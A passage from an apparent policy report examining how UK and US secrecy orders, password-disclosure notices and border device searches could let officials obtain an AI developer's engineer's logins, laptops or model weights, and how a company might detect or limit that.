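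### National security letters in the United States

American law imposes a similar ban on employees through national security letters, which are written demands that the FBI and some other agencies can issue without a judge's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* compares them to administrative subpoenas. They cover customer records, so an agency could not use one to get model weights or an engineer's password.

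The U.S. Code bars a communications provider that receives a national security letter, and any "officer, employee, or agent" of the provider, from disclosing the letter, with some exceptions. The ban applies only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or cause another harm listed in the statute. The recipient must also be told of the right to have a court review the ban.

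The recipient can obtain that review by petitioning a court or by notifying the government that they want it. Once notified, the government must apply to a court within 30 days for an order keeping the letter secret, according to the U.S. Code. The British secrecy sections contain no similar procedure. The difference matters to someone without much money, because sending a notice is far cheaper than starting a lawsuit.

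The law was much harsher in 2004, when a federal court in New York ruled on a recipient's challenge in *Doe v. Ashcroft*. The court held that the secret and unreviewable demand for records violated the Fourth Amendment and that the ban on disclosure violated the First (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The plaintiff is identified only as Doe, which illustrates how hard it is to fight a gag order. A person who can't admit to having received a letter cannot easily look for allies, raise money or explain to colleagues how they are spending their time.

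Congress later amended the statutes to address some of the concerns raised by courts and critics. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 again changed how secrecy requirements are reviewed and let recipients publish the extent to which they have had to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service. These changes make it easier to end a ban that has gone on too long. They would do little for a developer whose engineer has given up a login, since the login could be used in far less than even 30 days.

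### What the developer would know in four cases

In the earlier example of the engineer in London with a login to a US server, how much her employer learns depends on whom British officials approach and whether they demand secrecy.

Suppose an agency serves a surveillance warrant on the developer's London subsidiary. The directors, their lawyers and the staff whom the agency authorizes to carry it out are allowed to know about it, but the head office in California is not. The law bans disclosure to "another person", and a parent company is legally a different person from its subsidiary, so the London directors would need permission to tell the parent's chief executive. But the security team in California probably watches the logs for every office. It would see a new account, a changed setting or an unusual transfer of data and ask London for an explanation, which nobody there would be allowed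 to give.

The California team then has to decide whether to accept "I can't tell you." If it does, a thief with a stolen London account can say the same thing. The safer policy is to block the activity until someone explains it, even though this may disrupt a lawful warrant. The London directors could then ask the agency for permission to tell one or two people at head office.

In the second case, officials give a section 49 notice to a senior officer of the company, here a director, because the company also holds the key to the engineer's laptop. If the notice contains no secrecy requirement, the director may tell anyone, including the engineer. If it contains one, he may tell only his lawyer and the people the officials authorize. He will almost certainly need help from an authorized person, because directors do not usually know how to retrieve a recovery key. An administrator who helps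 him must be told about both the notice and the secrecy requirement. The logs should record that the administrator retrieved the recovery key for a particular laptop, and a careful security team would ask why, especially if the engineer hadn't reported a problem with it. The director could answer that he had approved the retrieval without saying what it was for.

The developer is best placed in the third case, where the engineer herself receives a notice without a secrecy requirement. She can immediately tell her manager, the company's lawyers and the team in California. Under the Home Office code, officials cannot add secrecy by amending the notice and would have to obtain permission for a new one. By then the company may have cancelled her login and begun checking what anyone has done with it since the police took her laptop. This depends on her speaking up, and she may be embarrassed about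 the investigation or afraid of losing her access for good. The company should therefore tell staff in advance that they will not suffer for reporting a notice.

In the fourth case she receives a notice with a secrecy requirement. She may consult her own lawyer, go to a Judicial Commissioner, and contact the issuing authority to check that the notice is genuine. She may not tell her manager or the security team. However, section 54 covers only the notice, its contents and the things done in pursuance of it. If the police seized her laptop before they gave her the notice, the seizure was not done in pursuance of it. On that wording she could still report that the police have the laptop, unless the search came with its own secrecy duty. Her employer would need no further reason to cancel every login stored on it. (She should ask her lawyer first, because warning people about an investigation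 can break other laws.)

If she reports nothing, the company has only its logs. It would notice someone using her password from an unfamiliar device or network, or at three in the morning. Officials would be harder to detect if they used her own laptop and hardware token over her home internet connection during working hours. The login would look normal, so the company could detect them only by what they did afterwards. An attempt to copy terabytes of weights should stand out, but reading a few research documents would not. Rules that require a colleague to approve sensitive actions would give the company another chance to notice.

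When the security team sees an odd login, it will naturally ask the employee who received the notice whether the login was hers. Her secrecy duty forbids her to reveal the notice but does not explicitly require her to lie. Still, even "I can't answer that" may reveal a good deal, so she would be wise to speak to her lawyer before replying. The company can avoid putting her in this position by suspending any login that looks suspicious and restoring it only after an in-person check. The team can then act on its own observations, without any employee having to disclose anything.

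### Clauses that require staff to report orders

A developer's employment contracts could require staff to report any government demand for their credentials, devices or help, but a contract cannot authorize what a criminal law forbids. An engineer under a secrecy duty would have to choose between breaking her contract and risking up to five years in prison, and a company that pressed her to talk could also face legal trouble.

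Most companies would therefore add an exception for anything the law forbids her to disclose. The exception makes the clause lawful, but it also means the company can't interpret her silence, since she would say nothing whether she had no order or had one she could not mention. The clause might even encourage secrecy, because officials who knew that every engineer had promised to report a notice at once would have a better argument for adding a secrecy requirement or for bypassing a senior officer.

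A reporting clause is still useful for events that carry no secrecy duty. An official may ask an employee for a friendly chat before any order exists, the police may give her a notice without a secrecy requirement, or she may lose her laptop. A rule that staff must report within an hour whenever a work device leaves their control, for any reason, would protect the developer in many of these cases. It would also be easier for a frightened employee to follow, because she would only have to say that she no longer has the device.

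The developer could also pay for an independent lawyer whom any employee can call at any time. British law allows an engineer to seek legal advice under both the surveillance warrants and the key disclosure notices, and she is more likely to do so if she already has a phone number. The lawyer would have to act for her, not the company. A fixed annual fee would be safer than hourly billing, because the company could infer from an invoice for six hours' work on a Sunday night that something had happened.

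### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regular statement that the publisher has received no secret legal order. A company might publish one every month and stop when it receives such an order, so that readers can infer that one has arrived. The name comes from the canaries miners carried underground to warn of gas.

Stopping a canary may count as disclosure under UK law, because readers are meant to infer from the silence that a warrant has arrived. The legal argument for canaries is that the company discloses nothing, since its statements were true when it made them and it then merely stops making them. But the UK ban covers the existence of a warrant, and a prosecutor could say that a company which stops its canary the day after receiving a warrant has disclosed that the warrant exists. The exception for general information would not help much, since it excludes anything that relates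 to a particular warrant. If the company keeps publishing the canary instead, it will be lying to the people who rely on it.

Companies can publish some statistics about the orders they receive despite secrecy duties. The UK exception lets operators release figures on warrants if government regulations allow it, and recipients of American national security letters may publish the extent of their compliance. These figures show how often a company receives orders, but they come out too late to protect a login.

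A company's canary also does not cover orders to individual employees, because the company cannot report what it doesn't know. A developer could ask every engineer with access to weights to confirm each morning that nobody has demanded her credentials. But an engineer who stopped confirming would face the prosecutor's argument alone and could go to prison. Most engineers in her position would probably keep confirming. Other engineers would forget to confirm while on holiday, and the security team would soon learn to ignore missing confirmations.

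A company that relies on the daily confirmation is worse off than if it had no confirmation at all, because it would take a compelled engineer's click as evidence that her login was safe. If every login expired after a few hours and engineers had to renew it in person at the office, an official could do less with a stolen login, and no one would have to send a signal. This would not stop an engineer from renewing her login when officials tell her to.

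## Stops and device searches at the UK border

Police at a British airport can demand the password to an engineer's laptop without suspecting her of anything, and she commits an offence if she refuses. They do not have to serve her with a written notice first, as they would at the London office.

Two laws let officers stop travelers at the UK border and search their devices. Under Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000, officers can stop, question, search and detain a traveler to find out whether she appears to have been involved in terrorism. Schedule 3 of the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 gives them almost the same powers to find out whether she has engaged in hostile activity for another state. Both laws apply at airports, seaports and international railway stations, to people entering or leaving the country. They also cover domestic flights, so officers could stop an engineer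 flying from London to Edinburgh.

Officers must follow a code of practice for each law. The current versions, which the Home Office published as drafts in July 2025, are *Examining Officers and Review Officers under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act* (2025) and *Examining Officers and Review Officers under Schedule 3* (2025). A minister presented them to a committee of MPs that September, according to Hansard (2025), the record of parliamentary debates. The government web page *Codes of practice for officers using examination powers at ports* (2020) listed them as in force by mid-October. The officers are normally specially trained counter-terrorism police. Immigration and customs officers may use the powers only in exceptional cases.

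### How a stop proceeds

An officer may start with a casual conversation about who the traveler is and where she has been. She has no legal duty to cooperate at this point. The examination begins when the officer requires her to answer questions, and the officer must tell her that it has begun.

Officers do not need grounds for suspicion to stop someone, but their choice must not be arbitrary. Under Schedule 7, it must reflect the threat from terrorist groups; under Schedule 3, it must reflect the threat from foreign states and people acting for them. Officers may consider travel patterns, a person's behavior, and referrals from other security bodies. An agency interested in a particular engineer could therefore ask the port police, before she lands, to look out for her.

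The officer must explain to the traveler that an examination does not make her a suspect. She must then give the officer any information she has that the officer requests. Prosecutors generally cannot use her spoken answers against her in a criminal trial, with a few exceptions such as a trial for perjury, but they can use what police find on her phone. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) describes four convictions that year in which police had found or traced the evidence through phones they examined at airports. Jonathan Hall is a barrister whom the government appointed as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to monitor how officials use these laws.

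Officers must formally detain her to question her for more than an hour. The whole examination can last no longer than six hours. Officers may switch from one Schedule to the other partway through, but the time already spent still counts.

An engineer has no right to a lawyer, or to have anyone told where she is, until officers detain her. Officers can allow both before then, and should where reasonably practicable. Once detained under Schedule 7, she can consult a solicitor in private at public expense, and officers must normally wait until she has done so before they question her. They need not wait if the delay would be likely to prejudice the examination, for example if she insists on a lawyer who cannot be reached in a reasonable time. The Schedule 3 code also provides for private access to a solicitor. A foreign national can ask officers to inform her consulate, but they may question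 her before it responds.

A developer's lawyers in California may not be much help within these limits, so the engineer would find a British solicitor's phone number more useful. If she lands in London at 7 a.m., it is 11 p.m. in San Francisco, and the full six hours will be over by 5 a.m. there.

Officers can search anything a traveling engineer has with her, using reasonable force if necessary. She must unlock her devices for them, with her fingerprint or face if needed. Police may keep a device for up to seven days to examine it, and may copy the data. They often copy everything because, as Hall learned, more and more devices must be downloaded in full before anyone can examine them properly.

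A work laptop is likely to contain confidential business material, which has some protection. Under the Schedule 7 code, an officer with reasonable grounds to believe that a device contains such material needs permission to keep, examine and use it. The permission must come from a superintendent or more senior officer who was not directly involved in the stop and who is satisfied that the police will store the material securely and use it only as far as necessary and proportionate. The engineer should therefore tell the officers early that the laptop holds her employer's confidential material. This may not prevent the search, but it brings in a second officer, whose decision the company can ask about later.

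Messages between the engineer and the company's lawyers have stronger protection. If officers believe a laptop contains legally privileged material, someone independent of the examination must separate it before the officers look at the rest. The engineer or her lawyer can suggest search terms for finding it.

The two Schedules differ mainly in purpose and in what police may keep. The new power over online accounts, described in the last row of the table, was not in force in late July 2026.

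| | Schedule 7 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What officers are trying to find out | Whether the traveler appears to have been involved in terrorism | Whether she appears to have engaged in hostile activity for, or in the interests of, another state |
| Questions about legally privileged information or journalists' sources | Forbidden | Allowed with independent or judicial authorization, which may come immediately afterwards in urgent cases |
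| Reasons to keep a device longer than seven days | Possible criminal evidence; a deportation decision | The same, and also a belief that the device could be used in a hostile act, or a need to prevent death or serious injury |
| Reasons to keep data from online accounts | To decide whether the person is a terrorist; possible criminal evidence; a deportation decision | To decide whether she has engaged in hostile activity; the other Schedule 7 reasons; national security; economic well-being where it bears on national security; serious crime; preventing death or serious injury |

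The codes require a traveler to answer questions, provide what officers ask for and not obstruct them. They do not impose a secrecy duty like the one that comes with a surveillance warrant, so once officers let her go, she can call her security team, which can cancel every login on the devices she had with her. But the police may have had those devices for six hours by then.

### How refusing a password becomes an offence

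The duty to give information covers passwords to electronic devices. An officer must specify what the person stopped has to provide and give them a reasonable opportunity to provide it. A person who knows the password and deliberately withholds it commits the offence, even if they have nothing to do with terrorism or a foreign state.

Muhammad Rabbani, of the campaign group CAGE, refused to give officers at Heathrow the passwords to his phone and laptop, saying he was protecting a client's confidential information. A court convicted him under Schedule 7, and he lost his appeal in 2018. An engineer who refused because her contract requires her to keep company information secret would have a similar reason, which would probably not help her much either.

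Deliberately obstructing a search, or trying to frustrate one, is also an offence. An engineer who entered a password that erased the disk would be at serious risk of prosecution. But officers can only demand information that she has. If she doesn't know a password because the company withheld it for the trip, she is not wilfully refusing to disclose it.

British police have no equally simple power away from the border, so an engineer who lives and works in London is currently easier to compel when she flies home from abroad than at other times. Hall calls the section 49 procedure for obtaining passwords "cumbersome" and considers the lack of a simpler one a gap, because it makes investigations more expensive and may lengthen detention before charge. The government is still at an early stage of developing a policy.

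### Whether the powers fit an AI engineer

Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 is a poor basis for stopping an AI developer's engineer at the border. Officers may use it only to find out whether someone appears to have been involved in committing, preparing or instigating terrorism. An engineer is not involved in terrorism merely because a terrorist asked her company's model for advice.

Ernest Moret's case led the government to spell out one limit on Schedule 7. Police examined him under it at St Pancras International station in London on April 17 and 18, 2023. Hall investigated, criticized the use of the power, and recommended that the code rule out using Schedule 7 for public order policing, which includes the policing of protests. The Home Office's *Revised Code of Practice for Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act* (2025) explains that the government agreed. The government added such a rule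 to the code more than two years after the stop, but officers may still examine someone whose protest activity suggests involvement in terrorism.

Schedule 3 could much more plausibly apply to an AI engineer. A hostile act is one that threatens national security, threatens the UK's economic well-being in a way relevant to national security, or amounts to serious crime. It must also be carried out for another state or otherwise in that state's interests. The person need not know that her activity is hostile, and the state need not know about it.

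The espionage guidance in the Home Office's Schedule 3 code mentions technological and commercial information among the things foreign agents may want. It also describes people whom a foreign service recruits for their legitimate contacts or business activities, sometimes without their realizing whom they are working for. An engineer returning from a conference where a supposed investor showed a keen interest in her work would fit this description well. Officers could examine her to find out whether a foreign service had approached her, and could read her messages with the investor.

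The definition covers any state other than the UK, including allies, so an American engineer whose company works with the US government could come under Schedule 3. Officers would still have to be looking for an act that threatened the UK or amounted to serious crime, and working for an American company is not such an act.

The purpose limit should prevent officers from using a stop to collect a foreign company's technology. They may search only to find out whether the traveler appears to have engaged in hostile activity, and only as far as that requires. Copying model weights so that a British company or agency could study them would serve a different purpose. Officers would have a much better legal argument for opening an engineer's research notes to check whether she had sent them to a foreign government, but they would still see what the notes contain.

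The limit is difficult to enforce because officers do not need to have or explain any suspicion. Hall notes that the European Court of Human Rights found in 2019 that Schedule 7's lack of a suspicion requirement makes it harder to hold police accountable. The UK Supreme Court had accepted the power a few years earlier, reasoning that the ports of an island nation are natural places to identify and deter terrorists. Hall still considers Schedule 7 justified.

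Schedule 3 may also make it harder for a developer to get a laptop back. Police can keep a device for as long as they believe it could be used in connection with a hostile act. A laptop that can log in to a powerful AI model arguably meets this test whoever owns it, since a foreign intelligence service would want it. The police would still have to show that keeping it was proportionate.

### Online accounts and section 178

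Under the current codes, officers searching a device may use it to view information stored elsewhere, such as emails on a remote server. If the example engineer's laptop is still logged in to her work accounts, officers may therefore be able to use it to read documents stored in the United States. They may not take her password and log in from another computer, and neither Schedule gives them the power to do so.

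Section 178 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would give police an express power to enter online accounts and copy what is there. It would work in the same way under both Schedules:

1. Police have searched or examined a device and are keeping it.
2. A higher-ranking officer, who took no direct part in seizing the device or questioning its owner, authorizes a constable to extract information from online accounts.
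3. The constable, or somebody acting for the constable, enters accounts that were accessed through the device before the search began. They may look at information only to decide whether they can extract it.
4. They copy information that was accessible through those accounts when the search began. They must stop using the power when the police no longer hold the device.

The section does not require a judge's approval or any suspicion by the senior officer. It also does not limit the police to using the traveler's own device, so it appears to remove the main restriction in the current codes. Hall expects the code to need amending and has called for safeguards against "overzealous data-grabbing".

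The section defines an online account as one that gives access to information held on an internet service. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives file storage, messaging, social media and email as examples when it describes the Act's wider powers over online accounts. The definition would cover the engineer's work email, shared documents and office chat. Whether it covers her login to the server that holds the model weights is less clear, because the police could argue that the server is an internet service, while the company could argue that it is a private machine on a private network.

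If the server does count, the power could cover the weights. The test is whether they were accessible through her account when the search began. They were if she could open the file without anyone else's approval. If she needed a colleague's approval and had not received it, the company could argue that they were not. If that argument succeeded, requiring two people to approve access would limit what police could lawfully take as well as what they could technically reach.

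Logging out before landing would not protect an account from the search power, because the section covers any account previously accessed through the device, however long ago. The company could protect the account more effectively by suspending it before the engineer travels, since nothing would then be accessible through it when the search began. The police also could not examine messages that arrived after the search began, even if they still had the laptop a week later.

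The company might instead cancel her login after it learns of the stop. The police would still have their authorization but could no longer open the account. If the engineer had asked for the cancellation, she could be accused of trying to frustrate the examination. The company would have a better defense if it automatically cancelled logins whenever a device left an employee's control, under a rule adopted long before she traveled. It should still take British legal advice on the rule, particularly if it has an office in London.

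Seven days would be long enough to copy a large model, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. According to Hall, the bill that became the Act proposed extending the seven days to 14. Under Schedule 3, the police could use the account power for longer if they had a reason to keep the laptop. The developer would have to rely on its own monitoring to notice the transfer.

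Parliament passed the Act on April 29, 2026. On June 29, the first regulations under it brought only some of its provisions into force, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. On July 26, the government's online copy of the Act still marked section 178 as not in force. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to bring section 178 into force on any day by regulations.

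### How often police use the powers

Police examined 2,401 people under Schedule 7 at ports in Great Britain in 2024 and detained 1,516 of them, according to Hall. Examinations have become much rarer, down from about 35,000 in 2014, but more intensive. The share of examined people whom police detained rose from around 15 percent in 2018 to 63 percent in 2024.

Devices are an important reason for the change, because copying a phone's data takes time and an examination can continue past an hour only if the person is detained. Across the UK, including Northern Ireland, about a third of the 2,501 examinations in 2024 lasted three hours or more. Hall says that almost everyone examined will have had to hand over a phone and its PIN, and that some left without their phones.

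An engineer on an ordinary trip is therefore very unlikely to be examined under Schedule 7. But the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for an engineer an agency has singled out. Hall's totals also cover only Schedule 7, so they do not show how often police use Schedule 3, which fits an AI engineer's case better.

The government publishes no figures on how many devices police download or keep at ports. It does publish figures on fingerprints and DNA, and Hall points out that a person's digital data is arguably far more revealing than either. He has recommended that police collect data on downloads, on devices they keep, and on access to remotely stored information once the law permits such access. He also wants them to consider publishing how often they examine the same person more than once. Without figures on downloads, a developer cannot tell even roughly how many work laptops police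 copy each year.

Hall is also concerned about how police store and retain the copied data. He thinks it is reasonably well protected against hackers while it is in secure counter-terrorism systems, but police inevitably transfer it to a "menagerie" of local, regional and national systems, each with its own rules. He is "entirely sceptical" that police can consistently review the data in all of these systems every ten years and either justify keeping it or delete it. A developer that can cancel a copied password within minutes has no way to revoke copied notes on how it trains its models, and it may never learn which systems hold them.

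## Device searches at the US border

Like British police, American border officers can look through an engineer's laptop without suspecting her of anything. Unlike the British police, they do not have to be looking for terrorists or foreign agents. But their own rules forbid them to use the laptop to read files stored only on a remote server.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people and goods at American airports, seaports and land crossings, sets out those rules in *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026). This directive replaced a 2018 version on January 1, 2026. It covers people leaving the country as well as people arriving, so officers could search the example engineer's devices on her way home from San Francisco to London.

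CBP describes the directive as stricter than the law requires. The directive is an internal policy that gives travelers no rights, and the agency could loosen it without Congress's approval. If an officer ignored the directive, the engineer could complain to CBP, but she could not base a lawsuit on the directive alone.

### What officers may look for

Most of the purposes in the directive are familiar, such as finding drugs, smuggled cash and evidence of terrorism, but a few apply directly to AI developers. Officers may search devices for evidence of "transnational theft of proprietary information", export control violations, and the illicit transfer of restricted or export-controlled information.

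An engineer who leaves the United States with research notes on her laptop fits the purposes of a US border search much better than those of a British search for terrorists. Her employer might welcome the search if she were taking the notes to a foreign rival, but the officers would see the notes even if she were not stealing them.

Officers may also search a device to check what a traveler has told them about her trip. If an engineer says she is coming for a week of meetings but her messages show she is coming for two months of engineering work, she may have an immigration problem unrelated to AI.

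### Basic and advanced searches

In a basic search, an officer looks through the device by hand. The officer needs no suspicion and may enter what they see into CBP's systems. In an advanced search, an officer connects equipment to the device to copy or analyze its contents. Connecting equipment only to get past a password, break encryption or translate a document does not count as an advanced search. An officer can therefore use equipment to unlock an engineer's laptop and then search it by hand without needing any suspicion.

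For an advanced search, officers need either reasonable suspicion that someone has broken a law CBP enforces or a "national security concern". A senior supervisor must approve the search. If officers rely on national security without any suspicion, the approval must come from a more senior official, such as the director of a field office, or that official's delegate. In compelling circumstances, officers may search first and notify the official afterwards.

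The directive does not define "national security concern." In June 2026 the US government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, so an officer could plausibly claim such a concern about the laptop of an engineer who works on those models.

An advanced search is riskier for a developer than a basic one. An officer scrolling through a laptop for half an hour will probably not understand much of the code on it, though they could photograph a page of results. An advanced search can produce a full copy, which specialists have time to study and which includes any login keys saved on the disk.

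The engineer should normally be present during the search, but officers may keep her from watching it. They should tell her beforehand that they will search the device and why. A supervisor can approve withholding this notice if giving it would harm national security, law enforcement or the agency's operations.

If a traveling engineer says that some files are communications with a lawyer, officers must consult CBP's own lawyers before searching them and separate the privileged material from the rest. Her employer's trade secrets get weaker protection. Officers must treat business information as confidential and prevent unauthorized disclosure, but they may still read it. Unlike British police under the Schedule 7 code, they do not need a senior officer's permission to do so.

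### What refusing a password costs

Under the directive, travelers must present their devices in a condition that allows officers to inspect them. Officers may ask for a password and keep it for as long as the search requires, but they must then destroy their note of it. They should not enter it in CBP's systems.

If the engineer refuses, officers may detain the laptop, try to break into it, or deny it entry to the country. The directive sets no fine or prison sentence for refusing. According to an analysis of recent cases on the legal news site Mondaq, it is still unsettled whether officers can legally compel a traveler to reveal a password without a warrant.

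The personal cost depends largely on the traveler's immigration status:

- A US citizen can refuse and still enter the country, because the government cannot exclude its own citizens. She may face hours of questioning and go home without her laptop.
- A permanent resident can generally return too. Officers may question her right to live in the United States, particularly after a long absence, but an immigration judge normally decides whether she loses it.
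- A visa holder risks being turned away. The officer who wants the password also decides whether to admit her, and a refusal can make the officer doubt her reasons for coming. If she lives in San Francisco on a work visa, she could lose access to her home and job.

A British engineer on a short business trip may be in an even weaker position than a visa holder. She would probably travel under the Visa Waiver Program, which requires visitors to give up most of their rights to contest a refusal of entry. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so officers could use the threat of exclusion to obtain passwords that they have no clear power to compel.

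Giving officers a false password is more dangerous than refusing. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man returning from the Dominican Republic with destroying evidence. They allege that he gave customs officers a "duress PIN" that erased his phone, Mondaq reports.

### Files on a remote server

Officers may examine only information stored on the device. They may not intentionally use the device to open anything stored only remotely. Before searching, they should ask the traveler to disconnect the device from all networks, for example by switching on airplane mode, or disconnect it themselves if there are security or operational reasons to do so.

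The example engineer's login to the server that holds the model weights should therefore be useless to an officer who follows the directive. The laptop cannot reach the server in airplane mode, and the weights are far too large to fit on the laptop. The directive also forbids officers to use passwords "or other means of access" obtained in a search to reach information stored only remotely. That wording should cover a saved login key.

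Work documents are less secure, because many programs keep local copies for offline reading. An email or research plan that an engineer's laptop has downloaded is on the device, even if the original is on a server. Engineers often don't know which files their laptops have saved this way.

The directive also does not cover what a traveler shows officers voluntarily. If the engineer opens her work calendar to prove that she has a meeting in San Francisco, officers may look at it, even if it is stored on a server. A printed invitation letter would be safer.

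### Who can keep the laptop and the data

CBP should ordinarily keep a device for no more than five days, but a port director or an official of similar rank can extend that period. After 15 days, a more senior official must approve each further extension, which can last up to seven days. The directive requires the detention to be brief and reasonable but sets no maximum number of extensions. The engineer should get a receipt for the laptop, so her employer can at least confirm that CBP has it.

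After the search, CBP has 21 days to decide whether to keep any of the copied information. It may keep evidence of a crime if it has probable cause, a stronger basis than reasonable suspicion. Without probable cause, it may keep only information related to immigration, customs and "other enforcement matters", a category that could be very broad. CBP may share what it keeps with other US and foreign law enforcement agencies, subject to information-sharing laws.

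CBP may also send a device or a copy of its contents to another agency during the search. It can do this without suspicion if it needs technical help, such as breaking encryption, but it needs reasonable suspicion to ask an expert to explain what the information means. An officer who found a file of training results would probably need such an expert.

The engineer may never learn that another agency has her files. Officers should normally tell her when they send the files, but they may stay silent if telling her would harm national security or law enforcement. They will not tell her if they are asking the other agency for help with counterterrorism or if a relevant national security alert applies to her.

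Under the directive, the other agency should return the device and destroy its copies when it has finished, unless it has its own legal authority to keep them, as it might for national security information. This exception is probably the weakest part of a developer's protection. An intelligence agency that lawfully kept a copy of the laptop's data would follow its own rules, not CBP's. It would also have any server keys stored in that data, though it would still need legal authority to log in with them.

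Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a separate agency that investigates crimes such as smuggling and export violations, has its own border search powers. Once CBP passes a device to HSI for investigation, HSI's own policy applies.

### How often officers search devices

CBP carried out 55,318 device searches in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. This figure comes from CBP statistics cited in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Peikoff, Salzman and colleagues, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to require warrants for phone searches at the border. Of these searches, 50,922 were basic and 4,396, about 8 percent, were advanced. Nearly a quarter of all the searches were of US citizens.

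The total was about 18 percent higher than in fiscal 2024, when CBP made 47,047 searches. CBP said those searches affected less than 0.01 percent of arriving international travelers, according to thevergetoday's *Customs border protection search phone airport rights*. A typical engineer on a typical trip therefore has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of a device search.

Officers do not choose travelers at random. George Anibowei, the petitioner in the Supreme Court case, is a naturalized US citizen and an immigration lawyer in Texas. His clients are often fighting deportation by the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP. Border agents have searched his phone at least five times. At a rate of one search per 10,000 arrivals, one person would almost never be searched that often by chance. In 2016 agents copied everything on his phone, including confidential messages with clients,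 and the government still has the data, according to Peikoff and colleagues.

Basic searches account for most of the growth since 2012. CBP searched 5,085 devices that year, and almost half of the searches were forensic, meaning that officers used equipment to copy or analyze the contents. Forensic searches have nearly doubled since then, while the total has grown almost elevenfold.

### What the courts have decided

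The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Courts have long made an exception to the warrant requirement for searches at the border. The Supreme Court has not said how far that exception applies to phones and laptops, so the question is left to the federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states.

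Two federal appeals courts ruled for the government in the summer of 2026. One was the Seventh Circuit, which decided *United States v. Eta* on July 6. Officers at Atlanta's airport had searched three phones by hand when Daniel Eta returned from Nigeria. He was already under investigation for an alleged international cyber fraud scheme. The court held that the officers needed neither a warrant nor suspicion, according to the National Law Review's *Your Phone Can Be Searched at the Border Without a Warrant* (2026).

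In *United States v. Alisigwe*, decided on September 17, 2026, the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Officers at New York's Kennedy Airport had twice scrolled through Chinwendu Alisigwe's phone and photographed evidence of bank fraud. The majority reasoned that border officers need suspicion for invasive searches of the body, such as strip searches, but not for searches of belongings, and that a phone is a belonging. It also held that officers may search for evidence of any crime, even one unrelated to the border.

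Judge Eunice Lee agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence, but only because the officers had reasonable suspicion. She objected to letting officers search a phone "with no suspicion and for any reason", according to the National Law Review. The majority limited its ruling to searches by hand and left open whether officers need suspicion for a forensic search. According to Mondaq, the ruling also does not settle whether officers may open data stored in the cloud without a warrant.

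Other appeals courts have set different rules, which the table summarizes from the petition and the two rulings.

| Appeals court | Search by hand | Forensic search |
|---|---|---|
| Second (including New York) | No suspicion | Undecided |
| Fourth (including Virginia and Maryland) | No suspicion | Suspicion of a particular offense connected to the purposes of border searches |
| Fifth (including Texas) | No suspicion | At most reasonable suspicion |
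| Seventh (including Illinois) | No suspicion | No warrant |
| Ninth (including California) | No suspicion, but without a warrant only to look for contraband | Reasonable suspicion, and without a warrant only to look for contraband |
| Eleventh (including Georgia and Florida) | No suspicion | No suspicion |

The Fourth Circuit did not adopt its rule for manual device searches until 2026, in an opinion published by FindLaw about a traveler who had landed at Dulles airport.

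The Ninth Circuit's rule matters most to American AI developers because it applies in San Francisco. It appears to stop officers there from reading an engineer's phone without a warrant just to learn about her work. But CBP's directive classifies export-controlled information as "digital contraband", so the government could argue that officers may look for controlled AI technology without a warrant, even in California. A court might reply that the Ninth Circuit meant only material that is illegal to possess, such as child abuse images.

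Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticized the Alisigwe ruling in Reason, argues that the usual reasons for border searches do not apply to phones, because nobody can hide a person in a phone and the government does not charge tariffs on data. He thinks officers should need a warrant, at least for citizens' devices. His argument is weaker for an engineer carrying controlled technology, because a state has a real interest in what technology leaves the country. Still, as Peikoff and colleagues point out, anyone smuggling data can upload it, cross the border with an empty phone and download it afterward.

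Anibowei's lawyers petitioned the Supreme Court on August 14, 2026, after the Fifth Circuit rejected his challenge to the directives themselves. On September 14, the government waived its right to respond, according to the Court's docket. The government did not concede anything by waiving, and the Court normally asks for a response before it agrees to hear a case.

Even a win for Anibowei might not fully protect a developer's research. Alisigwe and Eta were criminal defendants trying to keep evidence out of court. If officers read an engineer's notes but never charge her, there is no trial from which to exclude the notes. A warrant requirement would help her more, because officers would need a judge's approval before reading them.

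### The same laptop in the UK and the US

On a return trip between London and San Francisco, officers could search an engineer's laptop four times. UK and US search powers both cover departures as well as arrivals, though they differ in what officers could take.

| | UK port, under Schedule 7 or Schedule 3 | US port, under the CBP directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the search | Terrorism or hostile activity for another state | Any law CBP enforces, national security, immigration |
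| Reading files on the laptop | No suspicion needed | No suspicion needed |
| Copying the whole disk | No suspicion needed | Reasonable suspicion or a national security concern |
| Reading files on a remote server | Allowed through the laptop | Forbidden if intentional |
| Refusing the password | Criminal offence | Loss of the laptop for days or weeks; possible refusal of entry for a foreign national |
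| Keeping the laptop | Seven days, or longer for listed reasons | Ordinarily five days, with repeated extensions possible |

Once British police have a lawful reason to examine a traveling engineer, they can get more from her laptop than American officers can, because they can also use it to read remote files. Section 178 would widen that power once it is in force. American officers can read only what is on the disk, but they have many more lawful reasons to search it.

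The US government could already demand from an American developer most of what it would find in a border search. A French developer whose researchers visit California has more to lose from a search, because the US government may have no easy way to compel the company in Paris. The researchers' notes could be worth reading even if their laptops cannot access the model weights.

The difference over remote files also affects what a developer can safely do when it learns that an engineer has been stopped. In the UK, cancelling the engineer's logins might look like an attempt to frustrate the examination. In the US, the directive already bars officers from using those logins, so cancelling them doesn't deprive officers of anything they may use. But erasing the laptop remotely could destroy evidence that they are entitled to examine.

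## Raids, detentions and exit bans in China since 2023

The Chinese authorities can bar an engineer from leaving the country, and she may learn of the exit ban only when an officer stops her at the airport. Border officers in Britain and the United States can keep an engineer's laptop for days, but they usually let the engineer go within hours.

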